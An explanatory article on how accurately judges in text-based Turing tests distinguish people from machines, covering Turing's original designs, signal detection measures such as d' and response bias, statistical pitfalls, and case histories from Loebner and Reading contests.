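# How reliably judges in text-based human-versus-machine tests tell people from machines

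## How a text-based human-versus-machine test works

In a text-based human-versus-machine test, a judge exchanges typed messages with hidden parties and then says which are people and which are machines. The best-known design is the Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950 as a way to approach the question of whether machines can think. Organisers have held public contests of this kind since 1991, and in recent years researchers have run controlled experiments with language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. The hidden parties are called witnesses, which was Turing's word, and the human witnesses are called hidden humans. Many papers call the judge the "interrogator".

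Organisers of these tests collect verdicts from human judges, though news reports tend to focus on whether the machine passed or failed. Judges can mistake a machine for a human or a human for a machine. How often they make either mistake depends partly on the rules, which Turing left rather loose.

### Turing's game and his jury

Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) starts with a guessing game that involves no machine. A man and a woman sit out of sight of a judge, who knows them only as X and Y. The judge questions both and must then say which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to make the judge answer wrongly, while the woman tries to help the judge. Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth, although the man can claim to be the woman just as easily. The answers are typed, ideally over a teleprinter, so that the judge cannot use tone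 of voice as a clue.

Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the judge would "decide wrongly as often" as in the game between a man and a woman. The judge may raise almost any subject but cannot demand a practical demonstration. The machine may hide its strengths. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the judge asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The witness pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105621, which is 100 too low.

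In the paper, Turing also predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average judge, given five minutes to ask questions, would have at most a 70% chance of correctly telling which witness was which. Guessing would be right half the time, so even in this forecast the average judge may still do clearly better than chance.

Two years later, Turing changed the design in a BBC radio discussion, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952). A jury replaces the lone judge, and each juror questions a single hidden party that may be the machine or a person, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. *The Importance of a Human Viewpoint on Computer Natural Language Capabilities* (Warwick and Shah, 2016) quotes the broadcast's criterion that the machine passes if it fools a considerable portion of the jury, "who should not be expert about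 machines". Each jury has to judge "quite a number of times", and sometimes the hidden party is a man. Turing worried that jurors who feared the embarrassment of being fooled by a machine might answer "machine" every time "without proper consideration".

Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, gives two reasons for not using experts as judges. The first comes from a report Turing wrote in 1948. Turing held that whether we see intelligence in something depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself, and that someone who has worked out the rules of a machine's behaviour has little temptation to see any. Experts would therefore tend to dismiss a machine's apparent intelligence. If this was his reason, Turing chose his judges with their bias in mind. Gonçalves adds that ordinary judges would register a change in public attitudes that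 specialists might be too close to notice.

### How a forecast became a pass mark

Neither the paper nor the broadcast sets a numerical pass mark. The familiar rule that a machine passes if it fools 30% of judges is derived from the forecast that judges would be right at most 70% of the time, and therefore wrong at least 30% of the time. Warwick and Shah list "30% wrong identification" as the pass criterion for Turing's 1950 game, and they organised a 2014 event at the Royal Society in London to see whether any machine could exceed it. Claims that a program called Eugene Goostman had "passed the Turing Test" there were based on a wrong identification rate of 33%.

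The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* argues that the test is separate from Turing's forecast. It treats the percentage, the time limit and the number of exchanges as adjustable, and says Turing fixed them only for his prediction. *Who are you?* (2026), a study of machines that imitate particular people, makes the same distinction. Even someone who accepts 30% as the pass mark needs more than one afternoon of good results from the machine, because the forecast concerns an average judge's chances, and estimating those takes many trials. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024) points out that Turing never said how many judges to use.

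Turing's 1952 radio remarks also count against reading 30% as his pass mark. IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, by the philosopher Diane Proudfoot, reports that he expected it to take "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. Yet in 1950 he had forecast that a machine would fool 30% of judges for five minutes by around 2000. He may have changed his mind in between, but the simpler explanation is that he was describing two different achievements.

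Other scoring rules have better support in Turing's paper. In a 2004 introduction to it, the philosopher Jack Copeland argues that the game between the man and the woman is part of the scoring, so the machine does well if judges misidentify it as often as they misidentify the man. Proudfoot reads the standard the same way in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*. But recent experimenters mostly test whether judges can tell the machine from a person better than by guessing. A machine that judges pick as the human in 35% of games passes on the 30% reading but fails the guessing standard, if there are enough games to rule out luck.

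### What the judge knows in each form of the test

The form closest to the 1950 paper is the three-party test. The judge talks to one human and one machine at the same time, knows that there is exactly one of each, and must say which is the human. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran it on a split screen that looked like an ordinary messaging app. The judge started both conversations and had up to five minutes, with messages of at most 300 characters and no pasting. Judges then picked the human, rated their confidence on a slider and typed a reason. Most participants played eight rounds, four as judge and four as hidden human, and learned only at the end whether their verdicts were right. Conversations had a median length of eight messages and 4.2 minutes.

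Small changes to the verdict form change what counts as a mistake. At the 2014 event judges also knew that they faced one human and one machine, but the score sheet let them mark each witness separately as human, machine or unsure. That allows nine combinations, only one of them fully correct. One judge marked both witnesses as male humans, and another was unsure about both. Warwick and Shah note that a "right identification" can mean labelling both witnesses correctly or only identifying the machine. A judge who calls both witnesses machines makes a right identification only in the second sense.

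*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a Finnish experiment from May 2026 in which judges gave more than one verdict. Each judge sent a written question to a person and a language model, compared the two answers, chose the one they thought was human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. They did this at least three times before giving a final verdict on the whole interaction. While judging, each participant also answered another judge's questions on the same screen.

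In a two-party test, the judge talks to one witness and says whether it is human or machine. The 1952 jury took this form. *Who are you?* describes an online game of the same kind, in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model. The judge has no second conversation for comparison, so must rely on a general idea of how people write, and may not know how many of the witnesses are machines. Jones and Bergen point out that such a judge can go wrong by calling every witness human, or every witness a machine. A judge in a three-party test can't do this, because they must name one witness as human and the other as a machine.

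Some judges, called transcript judges, read a finished conversation and decide from the text alone, so they can't follow up on an odd answer or set a trap. Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, built a set of 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's games. In each pair, one conversation has a human witness and the other a machine, and the judge has to say which is which. In *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), people judged written answers from other people and from OpenAI's GPT models.

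The judge can also be a program. In 1996 the researcher Stuart Watt proposed the inverted Turing test, which a machine passes if it tells people from machines about as well as human judges do. Hager and colleagues gave their transcript pairs to language models and to commercial detection software. Like the judge in a three-party test, the program is told that exactly one witness is human and has to pick which one. *Beyond pass or fail* gave the same written answers to human and GPT judges, so the two can be compared directly.

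### The machines behind the screen

Accounts of the machine witnesses often mention ELIZA, a program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966. It looks for keywords in what a person types and uses fixed rules to turn them into a reply. For example, it might answer a sentence beginning "I am" with a question beginning "How long have you been". According to Gonçalves, Weizenbaum wanted to find out whether people would credit a very simple machine with intelligence. Enough people did that the tendency is now called the ELIZA effect.

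A language model has no such list of replies. It learned which words tend to follow which from a vast amount of text, and its developers then adjusted it using feedback on its answers. In a test, it writes each message based on the conversation so far and a prompt, a set of written instructions that the judge never sees.

A persona prompt tells the model what kind of person to imitate and how to write. Jones and Bergen's prompt described a young, rather introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They chose this persona because it did best when they first tried five prompts with seven models on other people. For comparison, they gave some models a plainer prompt, which told the model to convince the judge that it was human and supplied facts about the game and recent news, but no character.

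Timing can reveal a machine as easily as wording can, so Jones and Bergen delayed the programs' replies. They held each message for one second, plus about 0.3 seconds per character, about 0.03 seconds per character of the previous message, and a random pause to simulate thinking. A 50-character reply to a 40-character message would take a little over 17 seconds, not counting the random pause.

### A verdict and the true answer

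One game from the 2014 event, which Warwick and Shah print in full, shows how a verdict can go wrong. The judge, an actress and writer, asked the witness on the left for the worst memory of their life. After some clarification, the witness replied that life was wonderful and that the most painful memory was doing badly in school exams, where some grades had been good and some "quite bad". She asked the witness on the right what it had eaten for breakfast. It refused to answer "such a provocative question", asked what she did for a living, told her to calm down, and said it came from Odessa in Ukraine.

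The judge decided that the left-hand witness was definitely a machine and that the right-hand one was a human who was not a native speaker of English. The left-hand witness was a woman, and the right-hand one was Eugene Goostman, a program that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, so the judge made both kinds of mistake. Taking the program for a person is an example of the ELIZA effect. Taking the woman for a machine is what researchers call the confederate effect, because contest organisers often call hidden humans confederates. Warwick and Shah guess that the conversation with the program went better. The program asked questions and had a personality, while the woman's answers were reasonable but a bit dull.

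### The judge as a measuring instrument

That verdict depended not only on Eugene Goostman but also on the dull answers on the left and the judge's idea of what a person sounds like. Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's Test and the Philosophical Implications*, argues that the imitation game tests the judge's response rather than the machine's behaviour. She writes that nobody can infer from a fooled judge that the machine behaved like a human being, since the judge "may simply be gullible". Even if one rejects her wider reading of Turing, a verdict is weak evidence about the machine when nobody knows how often the judge is wrong.

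Results are hardest to interpret when judges do no better than guessing, because this could mean that the machine imitates people perfectly or that the judges are bored or clicking at random. Jones and Bergen addressed this problem by including ELIZA, a rule-following program from the 1960s, among their witnesses. If judges could tell ELIZA from a human, they were paying attention and the set-up gave them enough information to judge. They usually could, so inattention alone does not explain their failures against stronger machines.

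The check shows that judges can spot a crude machine, but it doesn't measure how often they err when both witnesses are plausible. Some judges also chose ELIZA for reasons that had little to do with how well it talked. One, 87% confident that ELIZA was the human, said of the other witness, who was the real human, "I hope a real human wouldn't be this hostile". A mistake like that comes from the judge's expectations about people, and might have happened with a better or worse program. Two-party tests offer a more direct way to see such errors because some of their conversations have no machine in them, so a program's skill can't explain why a judge calls the witness a machine.

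## What telling people from machines reliably means

In a two-party test, each verdict concerns only one witness, so researchers can count a judge's mistakes about people and mistakes about machines separately. Researchers often combine the two counts into accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct. They then compare it with the chance level, the accuracy expected from guessing, which is 50% when there are two equally likely answers. But judges can reach the same accuracy in different ways, some of which require no ability to tell people from machines.

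### Why accuracy can mislead

A judge who says "human" every time is right about every person and wrong about every machine. If half the witnesses are machines, this judge's accuracy is 50%, the same as tossing a coin. If 80% of the witnesses are human, the judge's accuracy rises to 80%, even if the judge reads none of the conversations, while the coin's stays at 50%. The nervous juror Turing worried about, who answers "machine" every time, would be right about every machine and wrong about every person.

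*Judging the Judges* (Rathi, Bergen and Jones, 2025) reports a two-party test in which student judges correctly identified 71% of the humans and 60% of the machines, for an overall accuracy of 64%. Machines were the witnesses in 395 of the 616 games (64%), so a judge who answered "machine" every time would have matched the students' overall accuracy. Unlike that judge, the students called humans human more often (71%) than they called machines human (40%).

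### Sensitivity and response bias

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate a judge's ability from the judge's preference for one answer. They first applied it to perception, such as whether a listener can hear a faint tone. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes how it helped explain why radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. Part of the reason was that some needed less evidence than others before calling a patient ill.

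Suppose each conversation in a human-versus-machine test leaves the judge with an impression of how human the witness seems. People seem more human than machines on average, but a dull person can seem less human than a lively program, so the impressions form two overlapping bell curves, one for people and one for machines. The judge sets a threshold and answers "human" whenever the impression is above it. Sensitivity, written d' ("d-prime"), is the distance between the middles of the two curves in standard deviations, a measure of spread. Response bias is the judge's tendency to favour one answer, which depends on where the judge sets the threshold.

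Nobody can observe these impressions directly, but researchers can estimate d' from the verdicts:

d' = z(share of humans called human) − z(share of machines called human)

The function Φ (the Greek letter phi) gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given position. Φ(0) is 50% because position 0 is the middle of the curve, and Φ(1) is about 84%. The function z does the reverse, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1.

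The formula gives d' wherever the judge sets the threshold. If the threshold is t standard deviations above the middle of the machines' curve, the judge calls a share Φ(−t) of the machines human. The people's curve lies d' standard deviations higher, so the judge calls a share Φ(d' − t) of the people human. Applying z to both shares and subtracting the machines' value from the people's gives (d' − t) − (−t), where t cancels and leaves d'. A judge who becomes more willing to say "human" therefore changes both shares but not d'.

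The usual measure of bias, written c, uses the same two numbers:

c = −½ × [z(share of humans called human) + z(share of machines called human)]

A c of zero means the judge has no preference, a negative c means the judge leans towards answering "human", and a positive c means the judge leans towards "machine". Some researchers count correctly identifying a machine, rather than a human, as a hit, which reverses the sign of c and leaves d' unchanged.

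For the students in *Judging the Judges*, z(71%) is 0.553 and z(40%) is −0.253, which gives a d' of about 0.81 and a c of −0.15, a slight bias towards "human". Rathi and colleagues also asked the language model GPT-4o for verdicts on transcripts of the same games. It correctly identified 92% of the humans but only 25% of the machines, so its overall accuracy was 49%, about the same as guessing. Its d' was still 0.73, not far below the students' 0.81, so its verdicts did distinguish people from machines to some extent. Its accuracy was low because it called so many witnesses human, a bias reflected in its c of about −1.04.

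Judges with equal accuracy can also differ in sensitivity. *Sensitivity and Bias*, a set of teaching notes by Georgeson, gives an invented example in which doctors and a computer look for tumours in X-rays. The doctors correctly classify 80% of the plates with tumours and 80% of those without, while the computer correctly classifies 98% and 62%. Both have an average accuracy of 80%, but their sensitivity, d', is 1.68 for the doctors and 2.36 for the computer. The computer distinguishes the two kinds of plate better, but it reports tumours too readily, which lowers its average accuracy to the doctors' level.

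Calculating d' for individual judges requires care because each may give only a few verdicts. A judge who calls every human "human" has a share of 100%, and z(100%) is infinite. Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, avoided this by adding 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. With this correction, a judge who says "human" to four people and four machines gets 4.5 out of 5 for both, which correctly gives a d' of zero. But if the same judge says "human" to two people and four machines, the shares are 2.5 out of 3 and 4.5 out of 5, and d' is −0.31. Because d' can change even when a judge answers in the same way, small differences between individual judges deserve little weight.

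The formula also assumes that the two curves are bell-shaped and equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that nobody can check these assumptions from yes-or-no verdicts alone, and that equal width is especially doubtful. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* notes that in perception experiments, trials with the target often vary more than trials without it. Something similar could easily happen here, because a set of machine witnesses that runs from ELIZA to a well-prompted language model may vary more than a group of students from one university. When the curves differ in width, a shift in the judge's threshold can also change d' slightly.

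### Comparing two-party and three-party results

A judge in a three-party test has two impressions to compare and can simply pick the witness who seems more human. The people's average is d' above the machines' average, but both impressions vary. When two independent impressions have the same spread, the difference between them has a spread √2 times as large, or about 1.41 times. The judge is right whenever the difference favours the human, which gives

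expected accuracy in a three-party test = Φ(d'/√2)

With the students' d' of 0.81, this comes to Φ(0.57), or about 72%. In the two-party test, their 71% and 60% averaged just under 66%. The same ability therefore produces a higher percentage when the judge can compare two witnesses, so a reader comparing 66% from one study with 72% from another might wrongly conclude that the second group judged better.

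The table gives expected accuracy at several levels of sensitivity, assuming equal numbers of people and machines. The strongly biased judge has a c of −1, close to GPT-4o's value.

| d' | Two-party test, no bias | Two-party test, strong bias towards "human" | Three-party test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 56% | 64% |
| 1.0 | 69% | 62% | 76% |
| 1.5 | 77% | 68% | 86% |
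| 2.0 | 84% | 74% | 92% |

In the technical sense, a forced choice shows the judge both things, at once or one after the other, and asks which is which. A two-party test has only one witness, so the judge has to decide how human is human enough. Bias can affect that threshold, as can the judge's beliefs about how many of the witnesses are machines. Georgeson warns against the common mistake of calling a task a forced choice just because the judge has to pick one of two labels.

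If judges pick a machine as the human in half of three-party games, a 50% win rate, they aren't separating it from the people it played against. A 50% pass rate in a two-party test can't be interpreted without knowing how often the same judges called real people human. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), the journal version of their experiments, mentions an earlier two-party study in which judges called GPT-4 human 54% of the time. If judges also call 54% of people human, d' is zero, but if they call 80% of people human, it is 0.74.

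The conversion rests on the assumption that a judge's sensitivity stays the same in both kinds of test. Vision researchers have checked this for simple images. In *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds*, Lesmes, Lu and colleagues (2015) measured how faint a pattern the same people could detect in yes-or-no and forced-choice tasks, and the results agreed closely once the calculation had removed bias. The assumption is less certain for conversations, because a three-party judge has to divide five minutes between two witnesses, which should make the task harder, but can put the same question to both, which should make it easier. The 72% is therefore a rough prediction, but it is good enough to show that two-party and three-party percentages aren't interchangeable.

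If two-party judges also rate their confidence, researchers don't need to assume the bell curves. They pair every human witness with every machine witness and count how often the judge rated the human as more likely to be human. This proportion equals the area under the ROC curve, and it estimates what an unbiased judge would score in a forced choice. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of language models as judges, inverts the formula above to calculate d' as √2 × z(area).

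A judge in a three-party test can still favour one position. In *Beyond pass or fail*, where judges read two written answers one after the other, GPT-4 tended markedly to pick the first, with a c of about −0.7 when asked to find the machine's answer. The human judges in the same series had no consistent preference. Organisers can randomise the witnesses' order, or their side of the screen, so that a position bias doesn't help either one.

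### What to do with undecided judges

Some tests let judges say that they don't know. Researchers in sociology who run imitation games between social groups use the identification ratio, which gives such answers a place:

identification ratio = (correct − incorrect) / all verdicts

The ratio is 1 if every verdict is correct, 0 if correct and incorrect verdicts are equally common, and −1 if every verdict is incorrect. Undecided answers count only in the denominator, so they pull the ratio towards zero. When nobody is undecided, the ratio is twice the accuracy minus one, so an accuracy of 72% gives a ratio of 0.44.

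*Cultural Competence in Context*, which reports the Finnish experiment, recoded a verdict as undecided whenever the judge gave it the lowest of four confidence ratings. Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were correct, 16 incorrect and 3 undecided. Subtracting the incorrect verdicts from the correct ones and dividing by the total gives 1/36, or 0.03. Accuracy is 47% if the total includes the undecided verdicts and 52% if it doesn't, so whether it is above or below 50% depends on how those three are treated.

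The same choice matters more when more people are unsure. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) had people work on tasks in small chat groups that could include undisclosed AI teammates. Participants then gave 1,572 verdicts on their teammates, 257 of them "not sure". The counts give 712 correct verdicts and 603 incorrect ones, so accuracy is 45% across all verdicts but 54% across the definite ones, and the identification ratio is 0.07. Sensitivity hardly depends on the choice. Yan and colleagues report a d' of 0.117 when unsure answers count as failures to say "AI", and leaving those answers out gives about 0.12.

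Judges can produce the same identification ratio in different ways. If 20 judges out of 100 are correct and the other 80 are undecided, the ratio is 0.20. It is also 0.20 if all 100 decide, 60 correctly and 40 incorrectly. In signal detection terms, an undecided judge has two thresholds, and Lesmes and colleagues model "not sure" as the answer for any impression that falls between them. Readers can see how wide this gap is when a report gives the numbers of correct, incorrect and undecided judges.

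### Agreement between judges

Agreement among judges does not show that their verdicts are accurate. Suppose every judge believes that spelling mistakes are a sign of a human. They will all mistake a machine instructed to misspell words for a human, and people who spell carefully for machines, so their verdicts can agree perfectly even if most are wrong.

Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that would arise by luck:

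kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa measures how much two judges agree beyond chance, without using the witnesses' true identities. A kappa of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Two judges who each call 80% of witnesses human would agree on 68% of them by chance, because both would say "human" 64% of the time and "machine" 4% of the time. If they actually agree on 84%, they exceed chance by 16 percentage points out of a possible 32, so kappa is 0.5.

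Rathi and colleagues report a kappa of 0.544 among people who read the same transcripts, and 0.429 between those readers and the judges who had held the conversations. They call this moderate agreement. Yet the readers mistook one version of GPT-4o, instructed to write informally and make spelling mistakes, for a human 84% of the time. If two readers each made that mistake independently at that rate, both would be wrong about 71% of the time. High agreement can show that judges share a way of deciding, but researchers need the true answers to find out whether that way works.

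### When judges fail to beat 50%

*Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) argues that Turing's test is a statistical one, so the outcome of a single game shows nothing about the machine. With many games, researchers usually test whether judges' accuracy differs from 50% by more than luck would explain. If it is higher by that much, they have evidence that judges can tell people from machines, and if it is lower by that much, they have evidence that something misleads the judges. If luck could explain the difference, the judges may be unable to tell, or the study may have been too small to detect their ability.

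The Finnish experiment had 36 judges. The researchers decided in advance that the model would pass if the judges' final accuracy did not differ significantly from chance, a rule that makes passing easier in a smaller study. The mean and spread reported in *Cultural Competence in Context* give a 95% confidence interval for the identification ratio of about −0.30 to 0.36, which would correspond to an accuracy between 35% and 68% if undecided judges had guessed. With 36 definite verdicts, at least 25 must be correct for the usual test to show that judges did better than chance. Judges whose true accuracy was 60% would reach that number only about one time in six.

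Careless judging also pushes accuracy towards 50%. If judges are right 70% of the time when they try but click at random in half their games, their overall accuracy will be 60%. Running more games doesn't correct this, because it only makes the estimate of that 60% more precise.

Jones and Bergen acknowledge that their criterion for passing requires showing that a difference is absent. Their ELIZA check helps, but a fair share of verdicts could still have been careless. Across their two five-minute studies, judges picked ELIZA as the human in 23% of games. If attentive judges never fell for ELIZA, as many as 46% of the verdicts could have been random guesses, half of them for ELIZA. In that worst case, judges whose true accuracy against a better machine was 65% would score only 58%. The real share of careless verdicts was probably lower, since some judges gave considered, if mistaken, reasons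 for choosing ELIZA.

To show that a difference is small, researchers can use an equivalence test, which reverses the usual burden of proof. They assume that judges can tell the witnesses apart to a degree that matters, then look for evidence against that assumption. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) sets out the procedure for comparing AI systems. Before the experiment, researchers choose a margin, the largest difference they would regard as unimportant. They conclude that two systems are equivalent only if the whole confidence interval for the difference, usually a 90% interval, lies within that margin. Small studies have wide intervals, so testing too few judges makes equivalence harder to show.

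*BEAGLE* (2026), which introduces a program that simulates students learning to code, applies such a test to judges' verdicts. In it, 71 people watched replays of code being written and said whether the writer was a real student or an AI. They were right in 450 of 852 verdicts, or 52.8%, and d' was 0.15. The margin for d' was 0.3 in either direction, and the 90% interval reached about 0.29, so the program passed narrowly. It would have failed with a margin of 0.25. A d' of 0.3 corresponds to about 58% accuracy in a three-party test, which not everyone would call negligible. Each participant gave 12 verdicts, and if some people were consistently better than others, an interval that treats all 852 as independent is somewhat too narrow.

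Because so much depends on the margin, *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the tightest one the data support and lets readers decide whether it is small enough. That study is about what language models can report about their own workings, but the same method can be applied to judges. In Yan and colleagues' experiment with chat teammates, the tightest margin is a d' of roughly 0.23, equivalent to about 56% accuracy in a three-party test. This is more informative than their statement that participants did no better than chance, because it limits how much ability the study could have missed.

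Detecting a small departure from chance takes many games. To have an 80% chance of detecting that judges do better than guessing, a three-party experiment needs about 190 independent games if they are right 60% of the time, and about 780 if they are right 55% of the time. Showing that accuracy lies within five percentage points of 50% takes about 860 games, even if the judges are guessing. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games, but divided them among six machine witnesses and two groups of judges. Undergraduates played 108 games against the model Llama with a persona prompt, and picked it as the human in 45% of them. That result did not differ significantly from chance, but it is also compatible with judges being right up to 64% of the time.

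## The two kinds of mistake in contests before language models

In the public contests from 1991 to 2014, the programs mostly followed hand-written rules or reused stored sentences. They often talked badly, but judges at every contest described below mistook some programs for people and some people for programs.

*The Confederate Effect in Human-Machine Textual Interaction* (Shah and Henry, 2005) reports that judges at a single contest mistook programs for people (the ELIZA effect) and people for programs (the confederate effect). A bias shared by all the judges can't explain many mistakes of both kinds, because judges who lean towards "human" will mistake more programs for people but fewer people for programs. If both mistakes are common, either the judges lean in different directions or they have trouble telling people from programs.

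### Boston, 1991

Hugh Loebner funded a prize for the most human-like program, and the first contest took place at Boston's Computer Museum on 8 November 1991. According to Shieber's *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994), the prize committee thought no program had a chance in Turing's game as he described it, so it made the task easier by limiting each witness to a single topic, such as dry martinis or women's clothing.

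The committee planned for six programs and four hidden humans. Rented computers failed, and the organisers started almost two hours later with only two of the humans. Each of the ten judges talked to each of the eight witnesses for about seven minutes. The judges ranked the witnesses from least to most human, then drew a line between those they took for machines and those they took for people. The ranking decided the prize, and the lines gave 80 verdicts, 60 on programs and 20 on people.

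On average, judges ranked both humans above every program. But eight of the 60 verdicts on programs (13%) were "human". Five of these went to the winner, a program by Joseph Weintraub whose topic was "whimsical conversation", which fooled half the judges. The other five programs received only three "human" verdicts out of 50. Two went to a program by Kenneth Colby that discussed relationship problems, and one to a program that imitated a seven-year-old.

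Cynthia Clay, one of the hidden humans, talked about Shakespeare. Shieber, a referee at the contest, writes that judges called her a computer three times, at least once on the grounds that no human "would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare". Robert Epstein, who organised the contest, counted only two judges who mistook a hidden human for a computer. The two counts can't both be right, because each judge gave only one verdict on Clay.

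Judges mistook people for machines in 15% of verdicts by Shieber's count, or at least 10% by Epstein's, about as often as they mistook programs for people. These figures give a sensitivity, d', of 2.1 or 2.4, so the judges could tell people from programs well, though not perfectly. The organisers had told judges to expect at least two humans, which may have forced one or two of the mistakes about programs.

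### How whimsy excused nonsense

Weintraub's program repeated judges' words back to them, much as ELIZA had 25 years earlier. When one judge complained about the weather and asked for a joke, it made a stock remark about weather and then asked why the judge needed to say they were ready for some fun. A reply like that would probably have exposed the program in a conversation about burgundy wines. But Shieber points out that whimsical conversation is a style rather than a topic. Judges could attribute the program's nonsense to whimsy and take any apt reply it happened to produce as a sign of a person.

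Shieber compares this with PARRY, an earlier program by Colby that imitated a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists who read transcripts of conversations with the program and with real patients did no better than chance at picking out the program. Paranoid patients typically give evasive and irrelevant answers, so the program's failures looked like symptoms. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, mocked the experiment by announcing a model of an autistic patient that never responded and would run on a typewriter with no computer attached.

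After the contest, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have unmasked his own program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, but the contest's ban on "trickery or guile" ruled this out. The program's success is poor evidence that it could hold a conversation, because its topic made its failures easy to excuse and the rules prohibited an easy way of exposing them.

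### Surrey, 2003

By 2003 judges could raise any subject. At that year's Loebner contest, at the University of Surrey, nine judges each had five-minute chats with eight programs and two hidden humans. They scored each one on a scale where 1 meant "definitely a machine", 2 "probably a machine" and 4 "probably a human".

Of the two hidden humans, Judge 4 gave the man a 1 (definitely a machine) and Judge 2 gave him a 2, while Judge 7 gave the woman a 1. These three mistakes make up a sixth of the 18 verdicts on people. Judge 4 also scored Jabberwock, the winning program, as probably human, and so made both kinds of mistake. The two people had higher average scores than any program, but both averages were below 4.

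Shah and Henry gave four of these conversations to 99 new readers, 46 of them children aged 8 to 12. Each person read one conversation and said whether each party was a human or a machine. Only 4 of 25 readers agreed with Judge 4 that the man was a machine, and 21 of 24 recognised that Jabberwock was a machine. But 19 of 31 readers agreed with Judge 2 about the man, and 10 of 19 agreed with Judge 7 about the woman. Judge 4 seems to have judged unusually badly, whereas Judges 2 and 7 misread conversations that misled many other people.

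Readers also took some of the judges for machines. Of the 25 who read Judge 4's conversation with the man, 19 thought the judge was the machine. Shah and Henry had started each session by discussing the film *I, Robot*, which may have led readers to expect a machine in every conversation. One boy called the hidden man a machine "because he knows a lot", which was similar to the Boston judge's reasoning about Clay.

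### Reading, 2008

Huma Shah and Kevin Warwick redesigned the contest when the University of Reading hosted it in 2008. Shah (2008) explains in a blog post that they thought programs weren't ready for Loebner's format, in which judges compared a program and a human side by side for more than twenty minutes. They kept the comparison but cut the time to five minutes. Warwick and Shah write that they also included some pairs of two humans or two programs without telling the judges. A judge who assumed that every pair contained one of each would misidentify one member of these pairs.

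The finals consisted of 96 tests. Elbot, the best of the five programs, fooled three of the 12 judges who assessed it, according to the news site IOL. Strickland (2008) reported in *Computers Take the Turing Test for Artificial Intelligence, But Fall Short* that all five programs fooled at least one judge, but none reached 30%. There were so few judges that fooling one more would have raised Elbot's score from 25% to 33%.

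The philosopher Luciano Floridi judged the contest with some of his students. In an account published the following year, they wrote that a couple of questions were usually enough to show that the best programs were nowhere near intelligent. Floridi asked whose hand he would be holding if he and the witness shook hands. The human witness objected at once that the conversation shouldn't mention bodily contact. The program Jabberwacky was asked a similar question, and the University of Reading's *Jabberwacky Transcripts* (2008) record a reply about déjà vu that ended "Hard to say".

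The organisers checked the group's verdicts. Shah and Warwick (2010), in *Hidden interlocutor misidentification in practical Turing Tests*, report that its members judged nine of the 96 tests and were right in five (fewer than 56%). The members had mistaken programs for people and people for programs, then written as though their verdicts were correct. Shah and Warwick blame the members' style of questioning, which they say relied on "power over solidarity".

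Nine tests are too few to show that Floridi's group judged badly. The group was right in five of them, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 27% to 81%, so the result is consistent with both guessing and quite good judgement. The organisers make a stronger point, that the group didn't know when it was wrong. A judge who remembers the questions that exposed a program, but never learns when those questions failed to, will overrate them.

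Other judges were also reluctant to accept their mistakes. On the Cambridge University Press blog, the organisers recall that some judges, on learning they had been wrong, asked whether the humans had been told to act like machines. The organisers had only asked the humans to be themselves.

### A professor whom nobody took for human

Warwick and Shah held their next tests at Bletchley Park on 23 June 2012, the hundredth anniversary of Turing's birth. The event had 30 judges, 30 hidden humans and five programs. Falk (2012), a journalist who was one of the judges, reports in *What It's Like to Judge the Turing Test* that the best program, Eugene Goostman, fell just short of fooling 30% of judges. Falk adds that some tests had one witness and others had two, in which case either, both or neither could be a machine.

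Falk relied on strong opinions as a sign of humanity. He decided one witness had to be a person because it said George Lucas "should be shot" for the *Star Wars* prequels. He was less sure about another, which said it had heard great things about Canada "except that Quebec is very French". He could imagine a program or a prejudiced or tired person writing that.

One of the hidden humans was Warwick himself, and none of the six judges who talked to him called him human. Warwick and Shah print one of these conversations in *The Future of Human-Machine Communications*. Warwick asked how the judge was, and the judge answered "I'm good". Warwick pretended to take this as a name and asked whether it was "like in the Good Life", referring to a British television comedy about a couple named Tom and Barbara Good.

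The judge didn't know the programme and asked what Warwick meant. Warwick answered only "Tom and Barbara", and when the judge asked again, he said they were a couple who had left the rat race. The judge asked if those were Warwick's names and how long ago he had left it. Warwick said he was still in it but that it was nice to dream. He added that he was "still very young" and looking forward to many things. When the judge asked what things, he mentioned life in general and the different emotions and feelings it brings. The judge decided that Warwick was definitely a machine.

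Warwick and Shah suggest that the judge's unfamiliarity with the comedy programme led to the verdict. That is plausible, because the joke looks like the output of a rule-following program to someone who doesn't know the comedy. The witness would appear to have spotted the word "good" and produced an unrelated sentence containing it, which is how ELIZA-style programs go wrong. His first explanation, two names with no context, would have strengthened that impression. The remark about emotions and feelings may have confirmed it, since a program pretending to be human might well make such vague claims. A judge who knew the comedy could have taken the pun as good evidence of a person.

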